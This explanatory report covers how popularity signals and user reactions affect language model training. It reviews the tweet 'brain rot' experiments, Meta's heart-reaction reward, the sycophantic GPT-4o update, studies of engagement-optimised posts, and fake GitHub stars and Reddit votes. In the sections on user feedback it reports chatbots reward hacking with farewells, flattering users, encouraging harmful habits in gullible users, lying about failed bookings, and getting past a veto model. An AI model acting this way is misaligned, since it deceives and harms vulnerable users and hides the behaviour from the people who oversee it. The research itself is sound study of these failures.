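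In a separate comparison, the researchers ignored popularity and had the AI model GPT-4o-mini sort tweets by content. Clickbait, exaggerated claims and showing off counted as junk, while accurate, well-reasoned or educational tweets counted as high quality. Human annotators agreed with 76% of the model's labels.

### More popular tweets, lower scores

The table shows how Llama 3 8B performed as popular tweets replaced control tweets in its training text. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, and the researchers told the model to think step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, here about 4,000 tokens. One of its tasks is to pick out the most common words. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and a higher risk score means the model complied more.

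| Share of popular tweets | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER, all tasks | RULER, common words | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 83.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 62.7 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 88.8 |

The drops were slightly larger in the 2025 version, from 74.9 to 57.2 on ARC-Challenge and from 84.4 to 52.3 on common words. The project's web page, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, still shows those numbers. The scores for the popular set are the same in both versions, and only the control scores and the mixtures changed.

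When popular tweets made up 20% of the training data, reasoning and the risk score barely changed. Beyond 20%, reasoning fell at an increasing rate as the share grew. The risk score jumped somewhere between 20% and 50%, then stayed level.

Tweets that GPT-4o-mini classified as junk did less harm than popular tweets. Training only on them lowered the ARC-Challenge score from 76.6 to 67.7, and replacing a fifth of them with high-quality tweets eliminated the loss. This doesn't prove that popularity predicts harm better than an AI's classification does, because the popular set and its control also differed greatly in length.

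Llama 3 8B was also the most affected of the four models. On ARC-Challenge it lost 14.9 points relative to its control, compared with 5.9 for the smallest Qwen model, 4.9 for the 7-billion-parameter one and 1.3 for Qwen3 4B, the newest of the four. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning, but it had no reported control run, so some of that loss could have come from further training of any kind.

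### Safety and personality

The safety results are less consistent than the reasoning results. GPT-4o rated how harmful each reply was, and by its ratings even the control tweets made Llama less safe. In the 2025 version, the risk score on AdvBench rose from 77.6 with no popular tweets to 91.6 with 20%, then fell to 80.2 with 50%. On a second safety test, the half-and-half mixture had the lowest risk, at 45.8, while both unmixed sets scored above 60. The revised figures are more consistent, but Qwen2.5 7B still had about the same AdvBench risk after the popular set (44.4) as after the control set (45.6), and a higher risk after the mixture of the two (61.4).

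The personality scores come from a multiple-choice questionnaire. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 before it was trained on tweets to 75.7 after training on the popular set. It also rose to 39.7 after training on the control set, long tweets that nobody had reacted to, and to 29.4 after training on the half-and-half mixture. Its narcissism score was 47.0 with the popular set and 21.9 with the control set, compared with 33.5 before training on any tweets. Extraversion also rose with the popular set.

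None of the three Qwen models gained more than 2.5 points for psychopathy relative to its control. The large rise is therefore a finding about one model's questionnaire answers and does not support a general claim about popular text.

The tone of the tweets may explain some of the change. Xing and colleagues ran automatic detectors over samples of both sets and found more insults, anger and negative feeling in the popular one. Milli and colleagues had found the same in the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected. Words like "I" and "me" were about four times as common in Xing's popular set. The researchers treat these differences as a possible cause, since they didn't test what happens when the angry tweets are removed.

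### Answers without reasoning

After training on popular tweets, Llama most often failed by answering without reasoning first. One sample question is why a student comparing hand soaps should change only the soap. The damaged model might reply only "The answer is A", whereas a good response would first explain that changing several things at once would hide which one mattered, and then pick "improves the reliability of the results".

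GPT-4o-mini sorted two models' wrong answers by type. The first model was trained on short tweets of any popularity, and the second on tweets that were both short and popular. The first got 402 of the 1,172 questions wrong and gave no reasoning in 30% of those cases, or about 120. The second got 501 wrong and gave no reasoning in 75%, or about 375. Shortness alone can't account for the difference, because both models were trained only on short tweets.

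The popular set lowered ARC-Challenge accuracy by 14.9 points relative to the control when Llama was asked for written reasoning, but by only 4.6 points when it wasn't. The two scoring methods aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is consistent with Llama mostly losing its tendency to reason step by step, and losing less of its scientific knowledge.

### Popularity without length

Xing and colleagues trained Llama on sets chosen by popularity alone and on sets chosen by length alone, to test the two parts of their definition of junk separately. In the table, the control set's score comes before each arrow and the junk set's score comes after it.

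| How they chose the tweets | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity only: none, or over 500 | 70.7 → 54.1 | 83.9 → 70.2 | 64.8 → 71.2 |
| Length only: over 100 tokens, or under 30 | 75.2 → 65.2 | 90.1 → 73.2 | 61.2 → 89.8 |
| Both | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |

Popularity had a larger effect than length on reasoning, at 16.6 points compared with 10.0. Length had a larger effect on long texts and a much larger one on safety. With 1,172 questions in the test, the choice of questions could by chance shift a difference between two models by around 2 points, which is far too little to explain a gap of 16.6. The difference between 16.6 and 10.0 is less certain, because we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. The researchers report only one score for each set and no repeated runs.

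The published versions of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* also differ on which tweets were junk. One sentence in the manuscript submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, describes the popular tweets as the control and the ignored tweets as junk, which would mean that popularity helped the model. The revised paper reverses the labels, which matches the definition of junk everywhere else in the study, so the manuscript probably contains a slip. The paper's most important result depends on which labels are correct, and releasing the exact training sets would settle the matter.

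Popularity matters separately because other filters may not catch it. A developer who removes short posts would still keep long popular ones. A classifier for writing quality might also keep them, if popular and unpopular tweets are about equally well written. The ICLR manuscript reports correlations of only 0.065 between popularity and GPT-4o-mini's quality labels and 0.076 between popularity and length, compared with 0.463 between length and quality.

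Those near-zero correlations may be misleading. The scale of the accompanying plot starts at several hundred reactions, which suggests that the researchers included only popular tweets. A weak link within the top few percent wouldn't rule out a stronger one across all tweets, just as height may not predict scoring among professional basketball players. The revised paper reports higher correlations, of up to 0.36, between quality and the engagement measures (apparently including length), and says that length is more closely linked to quality than popularity is. "Almost uncorrelated" is too strong, though popularity still seems to carry information that quality labels miss.

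### How much was the extra training to blame?

In 2026, Xing and colleagues added controls that let readers compare popular tweets with more realistic alternatives. They trained Llama on the same number of tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on randomly chosen tweets.

| Extra training text | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
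| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Long tweets with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Web pages lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, just over half of the 20-point drop from popular tweets. On RULER, web pages lowered the score by less than 4 points and popular tweets by almost 23, so continual pretraining in general can't explain the damage to long-text tasks. Random tweets also caused most of the RULER drop, but the short and popular ones lowered the RULER score by another 5 points and the reasoning score by nearly 10.

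Training on tweets chosen for popularity alone led to a reasoning score of 54.1, about 13 points lower than training on random tweets. Random tweets are the right comparison for deciding whether to filter by popularity, because they are what a developer would get without a filter.

Oddly, the table also shows that Llama was better at reasoning after training on long tweets that nobody reacted to than after training on cleaned web pages. This is weak evidence that ignored tweets are better training text. A million tokens is too little to teach a model much science, so these scores mainly measure how far the training disturbed abilities the model already had. Pretraining filters are meant to choose text that builds those abilities.

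The results also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step of training. When the researchers cut it to a tenth of the usual rate, the gap on RULER between the control set and the popular set shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. On ARC-Challenge without written reasoning, the model trained on popular tweets scored 46.3, close to the untrained-on-tweets model's 47.5. It had also learned the tweets less thoroughly. At ten times the usual rate, even training on the control set lowered the RULER score to 40.

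### Incomplete recovery

Right after training on the popular tweets, Llama scored about 30 on RULER. Further training on the standard 5,000 instructions repaired some of the damage, raising the score to about 72. Much of the initial loss was therefore a failure to follow instructions.

Xing and colleagues then increased the number of instructions to 50,000, with nearly five times as many tokens as the tweets. They also tried further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, which helped less. The best repaired models remained 17.3 points behind the untouched model on ARC-Challenge, 9 on RULER and 17.4 on AdvBench. The researchers concluded that the damage had become embedded in the model.

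That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Training on C4 lowered the reasoning score of an undamaged Llama, so it's no surprise that more C4 didn't repair a damaged one. A fairer test would give the control model the same retraining and then compare the two. The experiment does show that the effect outlasts a modest amount of ordinary retraining, but a large company would have far more data and better methods.

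The researchers also tried to repair the answers without retraining Llama, by having it revise them after criticism. When Llama criticized itself, it made more mistakes than before. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, its rate of skipped reasoning fell to about that of the untouched model. This doesn't prove that Llama could still reason well on its own, since GPT-4o-mini pointed out errors of fact and logic as well as missing steps.

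### What else could explain the popularity effect?

Muchnik and colleagues assigned votes to comments at random, but nobody randomized the popularity of these tweets. Popular tweets come from different people than unpopular ones and cover different subjects, and either difference could have affected the model. A celebrity's birthday greeting can collect 500 likes while a careful explanation from an unknown account gets none. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a large following can make a poor tweet popular.

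A better test would compare tweets by the same account, on the same subject and of similar length, that got very different numbers of reactions. If the popular tweets still did more harm, neither the account nor the subject could explain it. The researchers did not establish how popular text damages reasoning. One guess is that tweets spread more easily when they state a conclusion without arguing for it.

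Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reuses the design to test whether methods for choosing data can find the good samples in a pool of 50,000, 90% of them junk. The best method's selection was 87.6% good samples, which is useful for cleaning data. But the paper describes its junk as short fragments, excessive links and degraded text, with no mention of popularity, so it doesn't test whether popular posts are harmful.

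The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The weak effect on Qwen3 4B might mean that models trained to reason at length are harder to damage this way, but one model is not enough to tell.

### Why Reddit's 3-karma rule is a different case

These findings don't show that OpenAI harmed GPT-2 by requiring 3 karma, because the training data was different. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the linked pages, which averaged about 5,000 characters, whereas the models in the tweet experiment were trained on the popular posts themselves, which had fewer than 30 tokens each.

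The thresholds are also far apart. Xing and colleagues compared tweets with more than 500 reactions to tweets with none, and tested nothing in between. In their 2025 version, a long tweet with 3 likes, or even 400, belonged to the healthy control group. GPT-2 was also trained on WebText from scratch, whereas Llama already had skills that it could lose. Xing and colleagues warn against applying their results to other platforms, noting that Reddit has longer discussions organized by topic.

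Dolma's Reddit data is a closer match, because it contains the text people voted on. But its filters exclude very short comments and admit many that were barely popular. To find out whether training on high-scoring comments harms a model, someone would have to train some models on comments with 3 votes and others on comments with 3,000, keeping comment length and subreddits the same.

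## What does a model learn from its own users' reactions?

A chatbot trained on its users' reactions learns to get more of them, sometimes in ways that have little to do with better answers. In live tests, Meta's chatbot got up to 28% more heart reactions after such training, but it became less helpful by the company's measure and said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

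### How a heart becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on users' heart reactions. Users can press and hold a response and choose a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers first trained a reward model to predict hearts. In raw traffic, a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time and learn nothing useful. They therefore built a set of a million responses in which 10% had a heart. For each response, the reward model reads up to ten earlier turns of the conversation and estimates p, the chance of a heart. Training reduces

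loss = −log(p) if the user left a heart, and −log(1 − p) if not

Training on users' reactions differs from training on vote pairs because each response comes from a different conversation and has no second answer to compare it with. In a side experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using single labels instead of pairs lowered accuracy by only about 3%. But a heart on a single response may reflect the user's mood or the topic as much as the answer.

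Han and colleagues then used the reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, the reward model picked the best, and training made answers like it more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from changing too much from its original version. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). The researchers trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on hearts, then randomly assigned users to one of them. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

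| | Weight on hearts: 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% rise means about 280 more per million messages. Han and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37% for that rise, and 1% to 19% for the 9.7% rise. They treat every message as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave several hearts, so the real intervals are wider. The 28% rise is convincing, but the 9.7% rise could be mostly chance.

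The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not from users. Han and colleagues describe the drops as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. If the scores follow that formula, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. For the milder version, the figure would be 52%.

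### Why the chatbot said goodbye

People often leave a heart reaction as they finish a conversation. In Meta's training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The user may have been grateful for earlier advice, but the heart was attached to the farewell, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly and the chatbot then produced more of them.

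This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It also fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because a satisfying conversation leads to both the farewell and the heart, but adding a farewell doesn't make the conversation satisfying. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot wished them well and said goodbye each time. In another, it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

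Farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The share of responses with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if each added farewell had been twice as likely as other messages to get a heart, total hearts would have risen by only about 2%, but they rose by 28%. Most of the gain probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The average length of its answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

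Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking in the chatbot with the milder weight. But it said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original and asked only about half as many follow-up questions. It was developing the same habit, though not strongly enough to produce absurd conversations. The researchers suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the answer also scores well for helpfulness, but they did not test this.

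The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

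### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of truth or usefulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

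The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. However, users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The thumbs reward was only one of those changes. OpenAI had also altered how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no ablation, such as a test of the same update without the thumbs reward. The episode therefore shows that an update containing such a reward made a model more sycophantic, but not how much of the effect came from the reward.

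OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also says OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to shape its models, so the problem may have been the weight or form of the new reward rather than the use of clicks itself.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests of behavior, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts.

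The trial was also weak because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of reaction it had just trained the model to earn. A model that wins approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial. Asking users a week later whether the advice had turned out well would have been a more independent check.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

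### Does sycophancy come from feedback?

People tend to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people preferred AI that validated them unconditionally. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic: sycophantic answers must be more common among the model's high-reward answers than among its answers in general.

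Suppose a user states a false belief and a model writes 100 possible replies, 20 of which agree with the user. If 4 of the 10 replies with the highest rewards agree, training on those 10 pushes the rate of agreement from 20% towards 40%. If only 1 of the 10 agrees, training lowers the rate. Training can therefore increase flattery even when raters don't always prefer it. Agreement only has to be slightly more common among the top replies than among all the replies, and repeated training can compound the increase.

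But a model can be sycophantic without any training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models (Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). They tested whether the models gave up a correct answer when the user objected, agreed with the user's stated opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

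After pretraining and training on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the larger increases came after preference tuning, when Olmo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

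These results are evidence against the common view that preference tuning is the main source of sycophancy. They are less informative about GPT-4o, because none of the training stages examined used live reactions from a chatbot's own users. The GPT-4o update also started from a finished model that was already somewhat agreeable and made it more so.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. The preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the strongest preferences for agreement often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. A developer who penalized all agreement would also penalize many good answers.

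### Manipulating the few who reward it

A company has a fair chance of noticing flattery because it affects everyone who receives it. The problem is harder when a model behaves well with most people and badly with those who reward the bad behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behavior in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

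The researchers had one language model play the users and rate a chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, generated new conversations and repeated the process. The chatbot, Llama 3 8B, had already had safety training, and at the start it behaved well in almost all of the situations.

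The researchers tried four situations:

- Users in a therapy-style chat described a harmful habit, such as gambling, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them.
- Users asked for a booking that always failed, but couldn't see the error message.
- Users asked whether to try something risky.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

The chatbot learned to encourage the habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks, and agree with extreme opinions. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behavior.

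People with gambling problems probably wouldn't all reward encouragement, so in a second version of the therapy experiment, Williams and colleagues made only some users easily persuaded. The rest preferred honest advice. The chatbot could tell the two groups apart using notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were easily persuaded, it learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most reward because each group gets what it rates highly.

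When the easily persuaded users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to tell them apart by color preference, even though this had nothing to do with gullibility. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily persuaded users and 20% of those with the others.

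Standard tests largely failed to detect the problem because their questions lacked the clues that triggered the behavior. Scores for sycophancy and toxic language changed little after training, and not at all when 2% of users were easily persuaded.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing in ordinary safety training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking it had worked.

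The second defense was to have another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried several versions, including a yes-or-no question about harm, a written set of principles and a five-point scale. Vetoes often reduced the harmful behavior, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking experiment, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The veto model often failed to flag this new behavior.

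In the therapy and political chats, the veto model caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully. It had trained only on borderline conversations that passed the filter. Among these, the slightly worse replies apparently earned higher ratings, and the chatbot went on to produce even worse ones. If that explanation is right, removing the worst examples isn't enough, because the ranking of the remaining ones also matters.

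How far this result applies to real products is uncertain. The simulated users who took a risk always had a good experience, and the booking tool never worked. The ratings were also the chatbot's main reward, whereas Meta and OpenAI combined user reactions with other rewards. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. That seems plausible. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so even 2% of them would be 10 million people.

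### Posts written to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns to write popular posts. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, turn news articles into social media posts. For each article, a model wrote two posts, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the posts that most readers preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

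The researchers then compared each trained model's posts with those of the original model. "Engagement" means the share of comparisons a model won, not likes from real people. Another AI model checked the posts for disinformation, meaning claims the article didn't support.

| Model and training | Comparisons won | Change in disinformation | Change with a second audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred posts | 55.4% | +139% | −12% |
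| Qwen, preferred posts and comments | 57.5% | +189% | +77% |
| Llama, preferred posts | 52.8% | −15% | −25% |
| Llama, preferred posts and comments | 52.4% | −29% | −3% |

The paper's best-known result, in the second row, is that a 7.5-point gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 test posts. Some errors were small. In one example, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

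For Llama, disinformation fell while engagement rose. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and education instead of by short biographies. Disinformation then rose by only 9% on average, and fell in three of the four cases. The experiment shows that training for popularity can increase disinformation, but not that it generally does.

Other effects were more consistent. Populist language in campaign messages increased for both models and with both audiences, as did false or misleading claims in product descriptions. Only the product descriptions were tested with real people, who preferred a trained Llama's version to the original Llama's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

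The simulated readers saw the posts but not the articles, so they had little chance of spotting an invented number and rating the post lower for it. Real readers can sometimes spot one, and El and Zou note that this might reduce the effect. But many don't open the article either, as Glenski and colleagues found on Reddit.

### The case for using reactions

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to use their users' reactions. Clicks are free, plentiful and current, and they come from the people the product is for.

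Past reactions can also predict future ones. Han and colleagues had their reward model score answers from ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained to earn hearts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts when users tried those versions. A company could therefore spot an unpopular update before releasing it. This is strong evidence that the reward model predicts hearts, but it doesn't show that hearts measure good answers.

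Some evidence suggests that hearts reflect more than a passing mood. When the share of messages a person hearted on their first day with Meta AI was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still using it in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. But people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to return. Returning also doesn't prove that the chatbot helped them, since people who have become dependent on it return too.

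Han and colleagues also argue that expert annotators, who follow written guidelines, don't share the goals and values of ordinary users. This is a reasonable objection to relying on annotators alone, but the people who click aren't a fair sample of users either. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to find out who gave feedback and why. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited partly through AI forums and social media, so these figures don't describe all users or everyone who clicks.

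Their other criticism, which doesn't depend on the sample, is that ChatGPT's buttons made it easy for one person to rate one answer but gave groups of users no way to discuss what the system should do. A teacher who objects to students using the chatbot for homework might still give a well-written essay a thumbs-up, and the button would record only the teacher's opinion of the essay.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users know things a model can't work out alone. To test this, they inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in a piece of code or removing an essential detail. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often each model fixed the error.

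| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Full written feedback helped a lot, which is unsurprising when the feedback tells the model the solution. A thumbs-down is closest to the second row, where the gain was only 3 to 10 points. The gain from real users may be even smaller, because the feedback in this test was always correct. Real users sometimes reject correct answers, and some may click dishonestly to influence the model.

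Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used complaints from real conversations. With the feedback, Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89%, and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable than those for the inserted errors, because the AI judge that assessed whether each problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. Its agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors.

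The study has stronger evidence on whether AI judges can replace users. The researchers selected cases in which only the answer revised with feedback had fixed the problem, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better answer. It chose the corrected answer only 55% of the time when judging Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of the deliberately damaged answers. Judges made more mistakes on problems that models couldn't fix without help. AI judges may therefore miss the errors for which user feedback is most valuable.

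This supports collecting written corrections more than rewarding clicks. The researchers used the feedback to improve individual answers, and did not test whether training a model on it would bring the same benefit.

### Using clicks as a secondary signal

Meta gave clicks a smaller role in another project, a set of chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions developed from January 2024 onward. The stated goal was engagement, but the main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. The researchers considered users' reactions too noisy to be the main training signal, even after extensive filtering.

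They tried predicting five reactions, including hearts, thumbs-down clicks and written comments, but used only two: whether a user would give a thumbs-up, and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. They used these predictions only to help choose example answers for training. They also monitored features such as length and emoji so that the chatbot would not just learn to produce more of whatever raters liked.

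Rewarding hearts favors answers that end a conversation, while rewarding another message favors answers that prolong it, whether or not the user has anything left to gain. Rewarding both might balance these biases, but Nie and colleagues did not test that combination separately.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much those people used them. The method achieved its commercial goal, but these figures don't measure whether users were better off.

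Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 71% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the figure was only 44%. When the public tried version 12, the number of regular users hardly changed and usage fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores, and decided to treat any win rate above 65% as a warning.

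## How are popularity signals faked, and can the fakes reach a model?

People buy, trade and automate votes on a large scale. Researchers have found about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub, and Reddit reports removing nearly two million false votes a day. In experiments, planted text and dishonest ratings have changed small models' answers. However, no published study has traced purchased votes or stars into a deployed model, and nobody has measured how much text these votes and stars have pushed past a training filter.

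### Fake stars on GitHub

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to get stars that don't reflect anyone's opinion of the code. GitHub forbids all three. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. Users trade them, each starring the other's project. Companies sometimes offer gifts for stars, which then come from real people who may never look at the project again.

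The researchers built a detector called StarScout and ran it on a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contained 326 million stars. It flags two patterns:

- An account stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same group of at least 10 repositories, with each repository getting at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days.

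Innocent people can fit the first pattern, for instance by opening an account, starring a friend's project and losing interest. Fake accounts also star well-known projects, apparently to look normal, so a few suspect stars don't prove that a project's owner bought any. For these reasons, He and colleagues ignored repositories with fewer than 50 suspect stars, which left 6.0 million suspect stars in 26,254 repositories.

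They then kept only repositories that received more than 50 suspect stars in one month, and those had to be more than half of that month's total. Suspect stars also had to make up over 10% of all the stars the repository had ever received. By this standard, 18,617 repositories had fake star campaigns, involving 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

Fake star campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. He et al. put fake stars at no more than 1% of all stars in any month, though 3.81 million fake stars out of 326 million is closer to 1.2%. Fake stars are much more common among projects gaining attention. In July 2024, the peak month, 16.7% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars had a fake star campaign.

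Nobody outside GitHub can check whether a particular star is fake, so the researchers checked how many of the suspect repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub. By January 2025, 90% of the suspect repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were doing something wrong, but GitHub may have removed many of them for malware or piracy rather than for fake stars. The researchers also note that even a detector that was right 99% of the time would have wrongly flagged about 180 repositories.

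StarScout misses some fakes too. In a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed, it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts.

Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. He and colleagues infer that these were mainly bait to get people to download malware. Of the surviving repositories they examined, 23% were spam or malware and 17% were AI projects, including startup products and code for academic papers. Some investors treat stars as a sign of success, which gives startups a motive to buy them.

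The bought stars brought little real attention. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in real ones the following month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% rise in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. These are correlations, but they fit Shen and Sood's field experiment, in which bought stars attracted no further stars. Fake stars are more likely to mislead a training filter than a programmer, because the filter uses only the star count.

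How many of these repositories end up in training data depends on when a developer downloads the code. About 84% were active for less than ten days, so a single download of GitHub would miss most of them. Only 1,783 were still accessible when He and colleagues checked. Nobody appears to have compared their list with a public code dataset to see how many got in, although this would be fairly simple.

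### False votes on Reddit

Reddit is the main source of figures on fake votes on its site. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that chief executive Steve Huffman said in June 2026 that the company revoked nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day. The following month Reddit gave a figure of almost 2 million, which, according to Social Media Today, was a three-month daily average for votes on posts. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that the company's systems catch about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day.

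These numbers show that people constantly try to fake votes, but they don't measure how often the attempts succeed. Reddit did not report the total number of votes or an estimate of how many fake ones it misses. It also promotes its users' authenticity to sell advertising, so it has a reason to emphasize how much it catches. PPC Land reports that operators of automated accounts have used a privacy setting to hide posting histories, which makes the accounts harder for volunteer moderators to recognize.

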